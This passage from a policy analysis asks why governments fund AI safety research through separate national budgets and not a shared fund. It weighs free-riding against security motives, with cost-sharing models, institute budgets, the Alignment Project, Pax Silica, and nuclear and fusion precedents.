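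Suppose that every state publishes its results. The first state keeps paying until another unit is worth only what it costs:

60/G = 1, so G = 60

At that point, another unit is worth 30/60 = 0.5 to the second state and 10/60 ≈ 0.17 to the third. Each would have to pay 1 for it, so neither contributes, the same result as in the Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis example.

Together, though, the three states would value the next unit at 100/60 ≈ 1.67, well above its cost. They would do best to continue until

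100/G = 1, so G = 100

The extra 40 units are worth 60 × ln(100/60) ≈ 30.6 to the first state, 15.3 to the second and 5.1 to the third. The total is 51.1 and the cost is 40, so the three states together gain about 11.1.

The difficulty is dividing the cost. The second and third states would refuse to split the 100 units 60/30/10, even though this looks fair because it matches each state's share of the benefits. The second would pay 30 for an improvement worth 15.3, and the third would pay 10 for one worth 5.1, leaving them 14.7 and 4.9 worse off than if they had free-ridden. With an 80/15/5 split, all three states would gain, the first by 10.6, the second by 0.3 and the third by 0.1.

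The table gives each state's benefit minus what it pays. Rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, no fund (60 units) | 185.7 | 122.8 | 40.9 | 349.4 |
| Fund of 100, split 60/30/10 | 216.3 | 108.2 | 36.1 | 360.5 |
| Fund of 100, split 80/15/5 | 196.3 | 123.2 | 41.1 | 360.5 |
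| Secret results, no fund (60, 30 and 10 units) | 185.7 | 72.0 | 13.0 | 270.7 |

Even the 80/15/5 split is fragile. If the third state stayed out, the other two would still gain by setting up a fund of 90 units between them. The third state could then get 45.0 in benefits from that fund without contributing, compared with 41.1 as a member. To keep it in, the others would have to threaten to abandon the fund, which would hurt them as well. Barrett identifies this as a general weakness of international agreements: a punishment severe enough to work often hurts the other members too much for them to carry it out.

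The example also assumes that the benefit depends on total effort. If only the best single effort mattered, the second state might spend 30 while the first spent nothing. The first state would get 60 ln 30 ≈ 204.1 from the second state's research, more than the 185.7 it would have left after paying for a better project itself. So even the state that cares most may rely on the other, leaving the world with only 30 units of useful research.

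### The same states with something to hide

Now suppose that the first state still publishes its own research, but the fund would also require it to let its partners work with unreleased models, which would lose it some strategic advantage. If it values this loss at 5 units, the 80/15/5 split still leaves it better off by 5.6. But the three states' combined gain from the fund, before subtracting this loss, is only 11.1. If the loss is larger than that, no division of the bill can make all three better off, because the second and third states would have to pay the first more than the extra research is worth to them.

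The size of the loss would depend on the research and on what a government believes about AI. Chatham House describes the main prize in the competition between the United States and China as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. A government that believes it can win that advantage would put the loss from sharing far above 11 units for any research that might help it do so. For a study of bias, the loss would be close to zero.

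If each state keeps all its results secret, none of them can free-ride. The first state spends 60, the second 30 and the third 10, since each can use only the research it has paid for. Total spending is 100, the same amount that would be best for a joint fund. But the second state can use only 30 units of research and the third only 10, and much of their work may repeat what the first has already done. Together, the three states get almost 90 units less value than they would from the joint fund. World spending on safety research could therefore look adequate while most governments had far too little research to rely on.

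The first state, however, is no worse off than when it published everything. It has 60 units of research and a net benefit of 185.7 in both cases. Only the other states lose from its secrecy, so it needs only a slight strategic reason to stop publishing.

Its partners would then be willing to pay a lot to join. To move from secret national programmes to a fund of 100 units, the second state would give up to 66.1 and the third up to 33.0, together covering nearly the whole cost. The fund could now survive a strategic loss of almost 90 units, because the smaller states no longer have 60 free units to fall back on. If the leader turned down such an offer, it would be because it valued control so highly or because it did not think money could make up for a loss of security. In the second case, the comparison in units would be meaningless.

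Under the free-riding explanation, the smaller states hold back money, whereas under the security explanation the leader holds back access. The American limits on foreign testing in 2026 are an example of a leader holding back access, though not from a fund. Free-riding should also leave one state paying for most of the research while the others spend little, whereas secrecy should lead several states to pay for similar research separately.

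Secrecy also makes free-riding easier to prevent. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that people usually find it easier to cooperate on a club good, because they can exclude those who have not paid. A club of governments could share its results only with members. But the research that is safest to share is often research that scientists want to publish, and anyone can free-ride on published work. A club offers its members the most when it holds unpublished tests and techniques, which are also what the leading state is most reluctant to share.

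### Reasons other than secrecy and free-riding

Some governments may pay nothing because they doubt that advanced AI is very dangerous. From outside, they look like free-riders, but a free-rider wants the research and hopes that others will fund it. Neither a formula for sharing the cost nor better protection for secrets would persuade a government that sees little need for the research. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may also see safety requirements as a barrier to their own AI industries, much as they once feared that climate agreements would slow their growth.

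The institutes are also very young. The oldest opened in 2023, whereas governments took about two decades to get from the first proposal for ITER to a treaty. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating the international governance of AI would be premature and that the present variety of efforts is useful. That argument is about governance in general, and a modest research fund would not require a central authority. Still, officials who are busy hiring their first staff may not want to negotiate a joint budget as well. The institutes' youth will become a less convincing explanation if they grow and there is still no fund.

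Governments' wish to spend research money at home may be easier to accommodate. Small NATO allies paid generously for shared pipelines and depots that would stay on European soil, and an AI fund could likewise place laboratories or computers in the countries that contribute. It would then have to allocate some of its money by location rather than by the quality of proposals.

Governments may also expect companies and philanthropists to do the work. Developers have good reason to prevent failures that would embarrass them or drive away customers. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) finds that they probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the initial costs are high and competitors share the benefits, and concludes that public grants remain essential. It also suggests requiring developers to buy insurance from a mutual company that they jointly own. They would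 then jointly pay for safety research. A government that leaves the funding to companies is, in a sense, free-riding on them rather than on other governments.

Fear of how a rival will spend its money is harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a state may hesitate to invest heavily in safety if it expects competitors to spend the same resources on offensive AI or on getting ahead economically. It might have no secrets to protect in the research and no hope of getting it free, but still hold back because money spent on safety cannot be used to keep up. A funding agreement would reassure it only if the other side also limited its spending on capabilities, which is much more to ask.

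Elections make it less certain that partners will keep paying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that cooperation on AI safety needs commitments lasting years or decades, while new leaders often put competitiveness first and drop their predecessors' policies. A finance ministry that expects a major partner to leave after the next election has reason to keep its money at home, because the remaining members would have to cover the missing share or abandon projects already under way.

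## What government spending shows

The fourth premise of the security explanation is that the wish for national control accounts for more of the missing money than free-riding does. Governments seldom explain why they have not pooled money, but they do publish budgets, and the money should go to different places depending on which explanation is right. The table adds a third motive, the wish to spend research money at home, because it could produce many of the same results as secrecy.

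| | Security explanation | Free-riding explanation | Wish to spend at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total national spending | High where a government has advanced AI to guard | Low, except in the country with the most to gain | High where universities and companies want the money |
| Duplication of institutes | Many similar institutes | Few institutes, because small countries use the leaders' results | Many similar institutes |
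| Who holds back from joint work | The leaders in AI | Mainly smaller countries | Any government whose own researchers would lose out |
| Which subjects governments pool | Harmless ones, such as bias | Large projects that no country can afford alone | Any subject, if each contributor gets its money back |
| Response to a fairer split of the cost | Little change | More governments join | Little change, unless the money comes back |

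The number of national institutes is weak evidence by itself, since even a free-rider may want one to advise its ministers. Which states hold back, and from which subjects, matters more. In the three-state example, the smaller states held back money when research was public, whereas the leader was the first to turn to secrecy.

### Budgets of the national institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, and it has more than 100 technical staff. The institute is to receive £240 million over the years covered by the 2025 Spending Review, in which the finance ministry set departmental budgets, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That is 12% of a £2 billion plan for AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists other parts of the plan, including a twentyfold expansion of public computing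 power for AI research and up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit.

The American centre is much smaller. A letter from members of the US House of Representatives (2026) lists the centre's $10 million for fiscal year 2026 separately from the $55 million that Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, for AI research as a whole. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the centre's current budget as $11 million. The administration has requested $28 million for the centre in 2027, but the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

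Congress has not settled on a figure. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which would permit the spending but not provide the money. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026, but in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee was still working on a draft of its spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026).

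Elsewhere the published figures are older or cover only part of the work:

| Institute | Published budget | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | Testing, research, grants and advice to government |
| United States | $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Testing, standards and analysis of foreign models |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | The institute and its research programmes |
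| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Setting up the institute |
| European Commission | About €9 million in contracts, offered in 2025 | Outside technical help with risks from general-purpose models |

The European contracts are a small exception to the pattern. The Commission pays for them from the EU budget, to which all 27 member states contribute, and companies and universities from different countries can bid. But the member states had pooled this money long before anyone proposed to spend it on AI.

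The British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026. That is eight times the American centre's budget, though the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. Canada also spends far more on its institute than the United States does, relative to the size of its economy. Olson and Zeckhauser found the reverse in NATO, where the largest member carried more than its share. If small countries were waiting for the United States to pay for AI safety, their institutes should be less well funded than the American one.

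The American figure does not fit the security explanation well either. If security explained spending, the country with the most valuable AI to guard should spend heavily on research under its own control. It may be doing so through its intelligence agencies, or it may be free-riding on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by relying on them to test their own models. It could also have relied on the British institute, which tested American models at British expense. But in September 2026 the American government asked developers to keep new models from that institute until American agencies had tested them, which a government trying to save money would be unlikely to do.

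Officials' reasons for wanting a larger American budget support the security explanation. Gates and Szakal say the extra $17 million would help secure American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks and for analysis of the best Chinese models. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking the competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's main tasks. A common fund could hardly do this work for the United States, because even allies such as France and Britain are foreign competitors in the AI market.

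Governments are also building their research computers separately. The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. On the day it approved Obernolte's bill for the centre, the House science committee voted 29–0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law, which gives American researchers and students access to computers, data and software that they could not afford themselves. Free-riding should be less of an obstacle to a large computing cluster than to ordinary research projects, yet Britain and the United States have each chosen a national programme. They may fear misuse of a shared machine, or they may want the computers for their own universities and companies. European governments, by contrast, already buy supercomputers together through the joint organisation EuroHPC, so pooling money for such equipment is possible.

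### Britain's allocations in October 2026

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a set of AI programmes ahead of its annual budget. News reports put the total at about £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and got £621 million, a total that the government itself did not give. Four programmes that the government listed under security account for £415 million, and their amounts match those in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026):

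| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), plus disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
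| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |

Only the institute's £120 million clearly pays for research on making AI systems safe. That is 29% of the security money and 19% of the £621 million. The other three security programmes mostly use AI to protect Britain from attackers and disease. Some of their work would count as societal resilience under the Singapore Consensus, but a government could pay for all of it without learning much about why a model misbehaves. The £206 million outside the security programmes includes £60 million for investment in British AI companies, £60 million for research and procurement and £18 million for a chip-design academy.

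The £120 million is still a large sum for the institute, equal to half its Spending Review allocation. Britain gave it the money a month after the White House had tried to delay its access to American models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said of the whole package, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The Treasury also said the investment would reduce dependence on other countries. A government that knows an ally can easily cut off its access has good reason to spend at home, even if it has few secrets of its own.

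But British ministers did let two American companies support national security research in one of the most sensitive subjects, biosecurity. OpenAI promised the new biosecurity laboratory £100 million worth of computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million worth of credits, access and technical support. Together they may contribute twice as much as the British government, though in services rather than cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) includes these contributions in its headline figure of up to £300 million. Ministers named no other government as a co-funder of any of the four programmes, though Narayan called the laboratory "a major new global institution", which may leave room for one later.

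The announcement also shows why security motives are hard to distinguish from ordinary political ones. The chancellor, John Healey, promised a "distinctively British approach" that would defend the national interest, and the Treasury promised benefits "in every postcode", with a centre in Manchester and chip designers in Edinburgh. A finance minister would find it hard to make the same promises about a payment to an international fund, even if the research posed no security risk.

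### The Alignment Project

The closest governments have come to a common fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched on 30 July 2025. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The project started with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, computing power, and private investment for companies working on alignment. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, other governments, philanthropists and companies could join.

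In February 2026 new funders added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, and the institute named the first 60 projects. The institute had more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The winners came from eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

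The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names the funders but gives few of the amounts:

| Funders | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | July 2025 | Not itemised |
| Canada: the national institute and CIFAR | July 2025 | C$1 million from CIFAR |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
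| Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Not itemised |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Australia: the national institute | February 2026 | Not itemised |
| Microsoft, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | Not itemised |

Companies were important contributors. OpenAI alone provided about a fifth of the £27 million, whereas CIFAR's C$1 million was worth roughly 2%.

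The Canadian money also stayed in Canada. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR used it for four projects at Canadian universities. Each receives C$165,000 for one year and may receive the same amount for a second. One team uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another uses statistics to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, said that funding the researchers would build the country's economic resilience and cement its position as a global leader, while the directors of CIFAR's safety programme stressed the ties with international partners. This part of the project is coordinated funding, because Canada paid for its own share of a common programme.

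The rest looks more like a pooled fund. Grant recipients include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, so a programme led by the British government pays for research in the United States. They also include LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is not among CIFAR's four projects. Canada kept its own contribution at home, and a Canadian organisation also received a grant from the wider coalition. That arrangement would benefit a free-rider, though Canada did pay something.

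The Stanford project also fits poorly with the security explanation. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. They hope to make the results of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether changing a central part of today's language models makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, American AI companies could be among the first to benefit. The British government backed the project and presented it as one of three examples of the fund's work, which it would not have done if it were determined to keep such benefits at home.

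Officials can evidently regard research as important to national security and still want to share the work. The British invited partners, and at the launch Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that alignment was about "safeguarding our national security" and called for a coordinated global approach in the same statement.

Seven of the ten members of the international network have not joined: the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Secrecy does not easily explain this, because much of the work is mathematics, economics and learning theory, and a government can join without contributing a model or a classified test. A wish to spend at home does not explain it either, because a partner can reserve its contribution for its own researchers, as Canada's arrangement shows.

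Free-riding is a better explanation, because anyone can read published alignment research, whether or not they helped fund it. But saving money can hardly have been the whole reason, since Canada joined for about as much as a single large grant from the project. Some governments may have cared little about alignment, or their new institutes may have had no staff to spare. The American government had also dropped much of the previous administration's language about AI safety by the time the project began.

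The project's future is uncertain. In February the AI Security Institute promised that applications for the next round would open in the summer. On its current web page, *The Alignment Project*, it says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. The first round awarded more than £27 million, all that the coalition had raised, so another would have needed new pledges. Companies and philanthropists may not have made them, or the institute may have preferred a simpler grant programme of its own. If money was the problem, Britain could now solve it alone, because October's £120 million would pay for four more rounds of the same size. There is less reason to think secrecy explains the gap, since nobody gave it as a reason in the two earlier announcements.

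### Commitments on synthetic content

The international network had tried a looser arrangement for its November 2024 research agenda on synthetic content. Commitments totalled more than $11 million, including $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea and A$2.2 million a year from Australia. The United States set aside $3.8 million through USAID for a wider programme on safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content.

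Synthetic content should be one of the easiest subjects to pool money for. Every member worries about fraud and faked videos, and detection tools are much less sensitive than tests for biological weapons. The security explanation therefore predicts that governments would at least consider a joint fund for it. They agreed on the agenda and then paid for the work through separate national channels, as they might have done for a sensitive subject.

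Some detection methods do involve secrets, because forgers can learn to evade a detector if they know how it works. But that would be a reason to limit publication, and three friendly governments could have limited it together. Free-riding alone does not explain the spending well either, since South Korea and Australia both made commitments of several years when they could have waited for American results. The wish to spend at home best explains the Korean and Australian commitments, but it explains the American money less well, because that money was meant for work in other countries.

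The arrangement also shows how fragile coordinated funding can be. In July 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. Australia and South Korea lost none of their own money, but they might have if they had paid into a shared fund and the United States had then left it. Finance ministries that value this protection will prefer separate budgets even when secrecy is not a concern.

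### Pax Silica and security as a reason to pool

Security can also be a reason to spend money together. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the number had grown to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The network of AI institutes, by contrast, has stayed at ten members since 2024. When the EU joined Pax Silica in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented cooperation with allies as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

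In March 2026 the State Department also said that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, as quoted in The Tribune's *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary in charge, described the fund at the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance* as a way to "leverage public dollars". He had said that the United States would administer a consortium of investors, including the Japanese company SoftBank and two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) reports that the members might together manage as much as $1 trillion in assets, though this is not an amount they have promised to invest.

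If Singapore, Abu Dhabi and the United States fund the same projects, they will be sharing the cost of something they consider vital to security. But the official documents suggest that Washington would keep control of its part. In August, the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) invited proposals for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to about $50 million from the fund. Only American companies, universities and non-profits could apply. State Department officials would approve every foreign participant and advise on "burden sharing by foreign partners". An applicant who brought at least $25,000 from another source, which could be a foreign government, would get five extra points in the evaluation.

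On these terms, the fund is an American programme, and allies can invest alongside it. Partner governments would not jointly decide how to spend the American contribution, as members of a pooled fund would. The State Department also wanted other funders to pay for the system after the pilot. This arrangement suits a government that wants its allies to share the cost without giving them a vote on spending.

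It is not clear that the fund has spent anything. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had provided or the State Department had paid out. The public listing for the cargo project showed $0 in total funding, although the department had described a commitment of up to $50 million. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. They did not specify how they would carry out these commitments.

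Supply chains also give governments a reason to cooperate that safety research does not. No member of Pax Silica can mine, refine, manufacture and assemble everything itself, but the United States could pay for almost any AI safety project alone. Investors in a mine or a chip factory also own part of it and can expect a return, while funders of a published method for controlling AI agents get no financial return. The governments' enthusiasm for joint investment in minerals therefore does not imply that they would pay for joint safety research.

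Security concerns can also limit which countries work together. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) that the declaration's signatories were building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. A safety fund on this model would leave out China, whose developers could cause an accident that harms people elsewhere. But it might bring in American allies that have not joined the Alignment Project, such as Japan and South Korea.

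Britain had already used security as a reason to look for partners. At a NATO conference in 2024, it announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research involving GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and other organisations. According to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the laboratory would seek collaboration first with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. These governments already share secrets, so joint work is less risky for them than for members of a more open network. The announcement promised collaboration but not a common budget. Still, it suggests that a government can keep national control while cooperating with a few trusted allies.

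### Secret budgets and an offer nobody has made

Published budgets leave out some of the research that matters most to the security explanation. The National Security Agency does classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department has tested models for nuclear risks, but neither has published how much it spends. The security explanation predicts that the United States spends heavily on research under its own control, and large undisclosed sums would fit that prediction. Small sums would be surprising, given how often American officials call AI vital to the nation.

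The American total is a poor basis for choosing between the explanations, because someone committed to the security explanation could take a large public budget as proof that the government values control and a small one as proof that it is hiding the rest. The decisions about who may test American models are better evidence, because outsiders can observe them and they deprive the United States of some free help.

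The examples of cooperation are few and involve many of the same governments. Britain, Canada and Australia are the only governments in the Alignment Project, and all three are in the Five Eyes. They might have worked together for reasons of language and habit that would not apply to Kenya or France. With so few cases, a single minister's decision can change the pattern. If Japan joined the next British grant programme, the share of the network's members that had contributed to such a programme would rise from three in ten to four in ten.

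The best way to separate free-riding from the other motives would be to offer governments a fair formula for sharing the cost of openly published research, but no government has yet faced that choice. Each partner in the Alignment Project decided how much to give, and under the synthetic-content agenda each government was to fund its own programme. Adan and colleagues proposed a formula for the network in 2024, but its members do not appear to have tried one. If France, Japan and Singapore agreed to pay once the formula bound the others too, free-riding would have been the main obstacle for them. If they joined only after a promise that their money would return to their own universities, their reason for holding back would have been a wish to spend at home. If the United States refused to join even when its share was zero, that would suggest that it wanted control or lacked interest in the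 research.

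## Nuclear and defence cases in which governments shared sensitive research

No government has yet had to answer such an offer about AI safety, but governments have faced similar choices about nuclear weapons and defence. In several cases they conducted joint research on nuclear weapons, the most closely guarded technology of the twentieth century, so a national-security framing does not rule out joint research. The same governments refused in other cases.

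### Britain and the American bomb

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which the United States led and almost entirely paid for. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1943 to work together, and in 1944 they promised to continue the collaboration after the war.

In 1946 Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. It rejected a first bill, which the US Army had helped to draft, because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Many scientists preferred a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which was at first quite liberal about research. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, conservatives in Congress toughened McMahon's bill. Its "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information", according to *United States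 Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The McMahon Act took effect on 1 January 1947 and ended US nuclear cooperation with all other countries. This happened partly because the 1943 agreement with Britain was secret, which gave Britain little protection when legislators who had not seen it passed the Act. McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." American officials also could not find their copy of the 1944 promise. When the British sent a photocopy, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, questioned whether it was genuine, according to UK Defence Journal.

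Britain began planning its own bomb that same month and tested it on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. By 1958 it also had a hydrogen bomb. The Act had forced Britain to repeat expensive work but had not prevented it from building the weapon.

In 1958 Congress let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. On 3 July the two countries signed the agreement that restored the exchange, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. The historian John Baylis calls it "one of the most remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states". British officials told him that many American scientists, officials and politicians had agreed with President Eisenhower that the 1946 Act was a mistake and had worked with the British to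 undo it.

The United States was more willing to share nuclear secrets with Britain in 1958 than in 1946 because the secrets were worth less once Britain could build hydrogen bombs, and because British scientists now had ideas of their own to trade. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, had also made Americans keener on help from allies. Greater trust is an unlikely explanation, since the United States had more reason to worry about British security after Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. But the two governments agreed only to exchange knowledge and materials, and each went on paying for its own weapons.

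The American cut-off of AI models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, whereas full sharing of nuclear research took more than 11 years to resume. AI secrets also lose their value faster, because published models are only months behind the best ones. But a country without a frontier developer would struggle to find the chips and engineers to replace a model it could no longer use, whereas Britain could build a bomb with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. If the United States again favours partners with something to trade, a strong national institute may get a country into joint work. Money spent on that institute would then be a step towards cooperation, even though it appears in the budget as domestic spending.

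### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in Europe, where an ally's soldiers might have seized one. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have PALs too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly to inform the Soviet Union, which had to pay for its own locks.

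Jeffrey Ding, who devised the formula for strategic assets with Dafoe, compares this decision with later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asks why a leading nuclear power only sometimes helps its rivals secure their weapons, even when it would benefit from their safety. He attributes the difference largely to the complexity of the technology. An engineer can explain the principle of a simple lock in a speech. Later PALs sat deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and explaining how to install one would have meant discussing the warhead's design. They also required tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Rivals can therefore share a complex safety technology only if their scientists work closely together, which takes time and established relationships.

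American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment in 1988, and their laboratories began exchanging visits almost as soon as the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and they concentrated on procedures and general techniques, leaving out specific designs.

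Chinese and American laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994, but it was newer and had weaker political support. When Chinese scientists asked for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused. The exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

The United States also withheld PALs from Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, although it feared that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. It spent almost $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for guards, as the New York Times revealed in 2007. Pakistani officials did not want to reveal details of their arsenal, and they worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raise much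 the same concern about backdoors in shared AI systems.

Some AI safety methods resemble the early locks. Anthropic could tell other developers how it had built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons without revealing the secrets behind the government's list of warning signs. Methods that change how a model learns are closer to the later PALs, because a partner might have to see the training process and learn from the people who run it. But AI researchers can practise together on an open-weight model, which is a real system whose weights are already public. American and Chinese weapons physicists had no equivalent, because no warhead had been made public for them to study together.

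### Fusion research after 1958

In the early 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each tried in secret to control nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb. A working reactor would have produced enormous amounts of energy, but also neutrons that a government could have used to make plutonium for weapons.

Secrecy about fusion research began to break down in April 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, described Soviet fusion experiments in detail in a lecture at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. His hosts realised that both sides had been working on many of the same ideas. By the United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, the American and British governments had declassified almost all their work on controlling fusion with magnets.

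The governments that shared their research on magnetic fusion gave up little. Their rival already knew much of it, and a reactor was clearly a long way off. British scientists had announced signs of fusion in January 1958 and had to withdraw the claim within months. A machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field also reveals little about how to build a bomb. By contrast, the American government kept much of its research on laser fusion secret until 1993, because scientists in that field compress a pellet of fuel in a way that resembles the inside of a hydrogen bomb.

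Openness helped scientists check one another's claims. In 1968, Soviet fusion researchers reported far higher temperatures than anyone in the West had achieved, and many foreign colleagues doubted them. The next year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the result.

Governments kept paying for separate national fusion programmes long after they began sharing their research. The first big machine that several of them funded together, the Joint European Torus in England, started operating in 1983. ITER, which includes Russia and China, came later. Governments pooled their money when the next machine had become too expensive for most of them to build alone.

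Scientists already publish much AI safety research, and governments fund it separately, as they did with fusion after 1958. If fusion is a guide, secrecy isn't needed to explain why this research has no common fund. Few AI safety projects are expensive enough to force governments to pool their money. The more sensitive research is harder to share than fusion was, because governments opened fusion research when practical use seemed remote, whereas frontier models can already find weaknesses in software.

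### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

The Soviet Union left behind an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, many of whom had lost their jobs or much of their pay. Other governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay these scientists to do peaceful research. The Russian parliament refused to consider the agreement, so the centre opened only in March 1994, after President Yeltsin had won his struggle with it.

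GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists who had paid for the Moscow centre's projects by March 2001:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 126.6 | 45% |
| European Union | 98.3 | 35% |
| Japan | 36.4 | 13% |
| Other countries, such as Norway and South Korea | 16.2 | 6% |
| Companies | 5.7 | 2% |

Russia provided the building and local staff, exempted the grants from tax and kept the scientists' institutes running. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, think this equal treatment helped protect the centre from the anti-Western feeling that damaged other programmes. Both men later sat on its governing board, so they were not neutral, but the centre kept operating through Yeltsin's illnesses, when other joint projects with Russia stalled.

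The ISTC was almost a pooled fund. Money crossed borders, but no government had to pay for work it had not chosen. Scientists first needed their own government's approval for a proposal. The centre then sent it to the funding governments, which each decided whether to support it, alone or with others. Finally, the board had to approve every project by consensus, so any member could block one. American officials chose not to fund a rocket for launching several satellites at once, because the same technology could have launched several warheads. Before one meeting in 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and funded 31.

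The members did not have to share their weapons secrets. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the funders had no access to their scientists. Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit and could see only the records of the project they were checking. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less. The American government funded the projects knowing that nothing in the agreements stopped these scientists from spending the rest of the year on Russian nuclear weapons.

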